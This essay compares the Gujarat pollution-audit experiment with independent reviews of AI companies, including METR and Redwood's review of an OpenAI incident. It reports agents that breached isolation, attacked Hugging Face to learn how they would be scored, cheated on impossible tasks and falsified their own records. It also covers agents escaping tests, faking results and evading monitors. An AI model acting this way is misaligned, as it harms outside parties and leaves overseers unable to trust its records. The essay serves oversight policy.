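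*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, measured how groups look for information after their members have made a choice. In the study, 201 employees and managers each chose an option individually and then joined a group of three. In some groups all three members had chosen the same option, and in others one had chosen differently. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. When the groups looked for more information, those that agreed tended to pick material that supported their choice, a bias called selective exposure. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

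These experiments support hiring and keeping people who really disagree, which is hard at a company that optimists join and doubters leave. They provide less evidence about strategic silence, because nobody in them stood to lose money or a job by speaking. At the battery company, a silent engineer might speak up once an appointed critic had mentioned the failed cells, or he might decide that the critic was dealing with the problem and keep quiet.

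A red team can produce evidence as well as arguments, which gives it an advantage over a devil's advocate. Listeners can discount arguments from someone paid to object, but when they see a safeguard fail, they don't have to rely on the tester's opinion. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) gives the example of a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found weaknesses in unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

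### Who should pay the reviewer?

An outside reviewer has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays him. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a 1996 court order, plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator.

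As safeguards, the rules already barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

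Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings most closely matched those of the colleges earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

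Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found in both groups. The table is based on their estimates across eight pollutants.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
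| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80% and made a pass far more informative. Under the old system, a plant's reading had a 56% chance of being within the limit before anyone saw the audit, and a pass raised that to at most 66%. Under the new system, a pass meant a chance of up to 92%.

The old auditors had lied by reporting readings just under the limit for dust and soot. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

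Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported about 18 percentage points fewer passes at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms ending up in that system. Firms that were willing to fake readings for a paying client became much more honest when the client could neither hire nor fire them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator being much more likely to punish extreme violations, which meant honest audits gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to change. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading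 was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and the strictest limit on their influence roughly halves the estimate. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. Two years may have been too short for plants to find ways to corrupt the colleges as well.

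Safeguards against softened reports probably depend on one another. In an invented example, an auditor makes $3 million a year from one client and thinks a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, so honesty costs him an expected $1.2 million. If there is a 20% chance that a second team exposes a softened report, and exposure would cost him $5 million in other work, softening it costs an expected $1 million, which still leaves him $200,000 better off than honesty would. If someone other than the client chooses next year's auditor by lot, honesty costs him nothing, and the same 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter him from softening the report.

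### The review of OpenAI's records

AI companies have started to let outsiders examine their failures as well as their products. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

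METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

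OpenAI controlled what the reviewers could see. They could not search its systems and had to ask for data. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too. The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI was investigating properly.

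OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. But the reviewers got a useful concession, a statement at the front of their report about what was missing. Apart from the cuts they mark, the reviewers write, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This helps readers because the reviewers saw the missing material and readers can't.

They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

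The review gave the public a better idea of the attack's scale and purpose. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. The reviewers concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face more to learn how an automated program would score them than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made while testing whether they could alter their own records.

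Outsiders still rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why its safeguards failed. That account is in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI hired, helped validate the key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before OpenAI published it and did not check its claims.

The reviewers acknowledge several limits in their work. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes missed for a while, and they tended to accept the attackers' view of their own actions. The reviewers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt that they would have caught them all.

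METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. But it had another stake, because it needs companies to keep inviting it in. The reviewers write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from doing so. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Gujarat auditors softened reports to win the next contract, and a reviewer who works for free can feel a milder form of the same pressure if the company decides whether he can return. OpenAI's later dismissal of METR's technical contact, for reasons still in dispute, may have added to that pressure.

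METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. This goes further than the review at OpenAI, where the reviewers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their agreed questions did not cover training.

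### Inside and outside teams

Outside reviewers can also find problems before an incident reveals them. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that AI agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's agents did both on a large scale. The report had identified the general problem but did not prevent the attack.

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team does similar work inside the company. Evan Hubinger introduced the team in January 2024. Its job was to find ways the company's own safety methods could fail. In its first paper, the team deliberately trained models to misbehave in certain situations and showed that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The result was awkward for Anthropic, which relied on such training, but the company let the team publish it.

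Both teams examined a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR and answered its written and spoken questions. An internal team can investigate further because it sees the models every day and can spend months on an experiment. But its managers can overrule it, and its members hold shares in the company they are checking unless the company pays them in cash instead. An outside team is freer to disagree but may not know which documents to ask for.

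Many AI companies don't promise even an internal check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior post resembling a chief risk officer. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises.

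Nobody seems to have measured whether inside or outside teams find more flaws. Researchers could plant a flaw in a model and see which team reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions and checks whether the monitor notices.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary AI models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The colleges in Gujarat had instruments that worked, so the main problem there was getting auditors to report the readings. An honest AI auditor may still pass a dangerous model because the available tests can't detect the danger.

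### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included independent audits. The agreement's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

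*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, will each hire an external auditor by 31 December. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

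The table compares these terms with the Gujarat systems and the review at OpenAI.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The plant | Random draw | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | The plant | Central fund | No fee, but free use of models | Presumably each company |
| Who repeats the checks | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody | Not in the published deadlines |
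| Who sees the results | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | Not in the published deadlines |

Under the accord, auditors are selected, and most likely paid, much as they were in the Gujarat system, where 29% of readings were false passes. But that figure is a poor forecast for AI audits. An environmental auditor in Gujarat was one of dozens and could fake a reading without anyone outside the state hearing about it. A well-known firm that audits OpenAI would risk its reputation on a report that journalists, rivals and former employees would examine. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect. They add that recent American history, including the credit ratings given to mortgage securities before 2008, suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight.

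None of the published deadlines requires an auditor to publish anything or report to the government, so outsiders may have no report to examine. If only the company and its board committee see the findings, an audit may still lead to improvements, but the public would learn little more than that it took place. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, and the plants at greatest risk of closure cleaned up. A company that breaks a voluntary accord may face only embarrassment, and perhaps not even that if the audit stays private.

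An auditor also needs a standard to check against. The six companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and each company will apparently write its own standards. Stelling and colleagues found that existing safety policies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to violate. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published policy, but this gives the company a reason to keep the policy vague. In Gujarat, the law set the dust limit at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so auditors could falsify a reading but could not change the limit.

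The volume of material also limits what reviewers can check. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An auditor could also read a random sample of the rest. If 1% of all transcripts showed serious misconduct, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a million did, the auditor would need to sample about three million transcripts for the same chance. An auditor can therefore use random samples to find out whether a problem is common, but an agent needs to escape only once. For rare dangers, deliberate attacks by a red team are a better use of time than sampling.

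The companies could borrow from the Gujarat reform without waiting for a new law, by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body draw each company's auditor from an approved list. Trump's planned ten-person oversight board, mentioned in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), might serve as that body if its members had no stake in the companies. A second team could then repeat some of the tests.

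Assigning auditors at random has practical problems. Few people can evaluate frontier models, a new auditor needs time to learn a company's systems, and companies do not want an outsider they did not choose to see their trade secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where clients are complicated, which would give them time to learn. Strict confidentiality rules could protect the secrets, as long as the company does not decide which findings count as secret.
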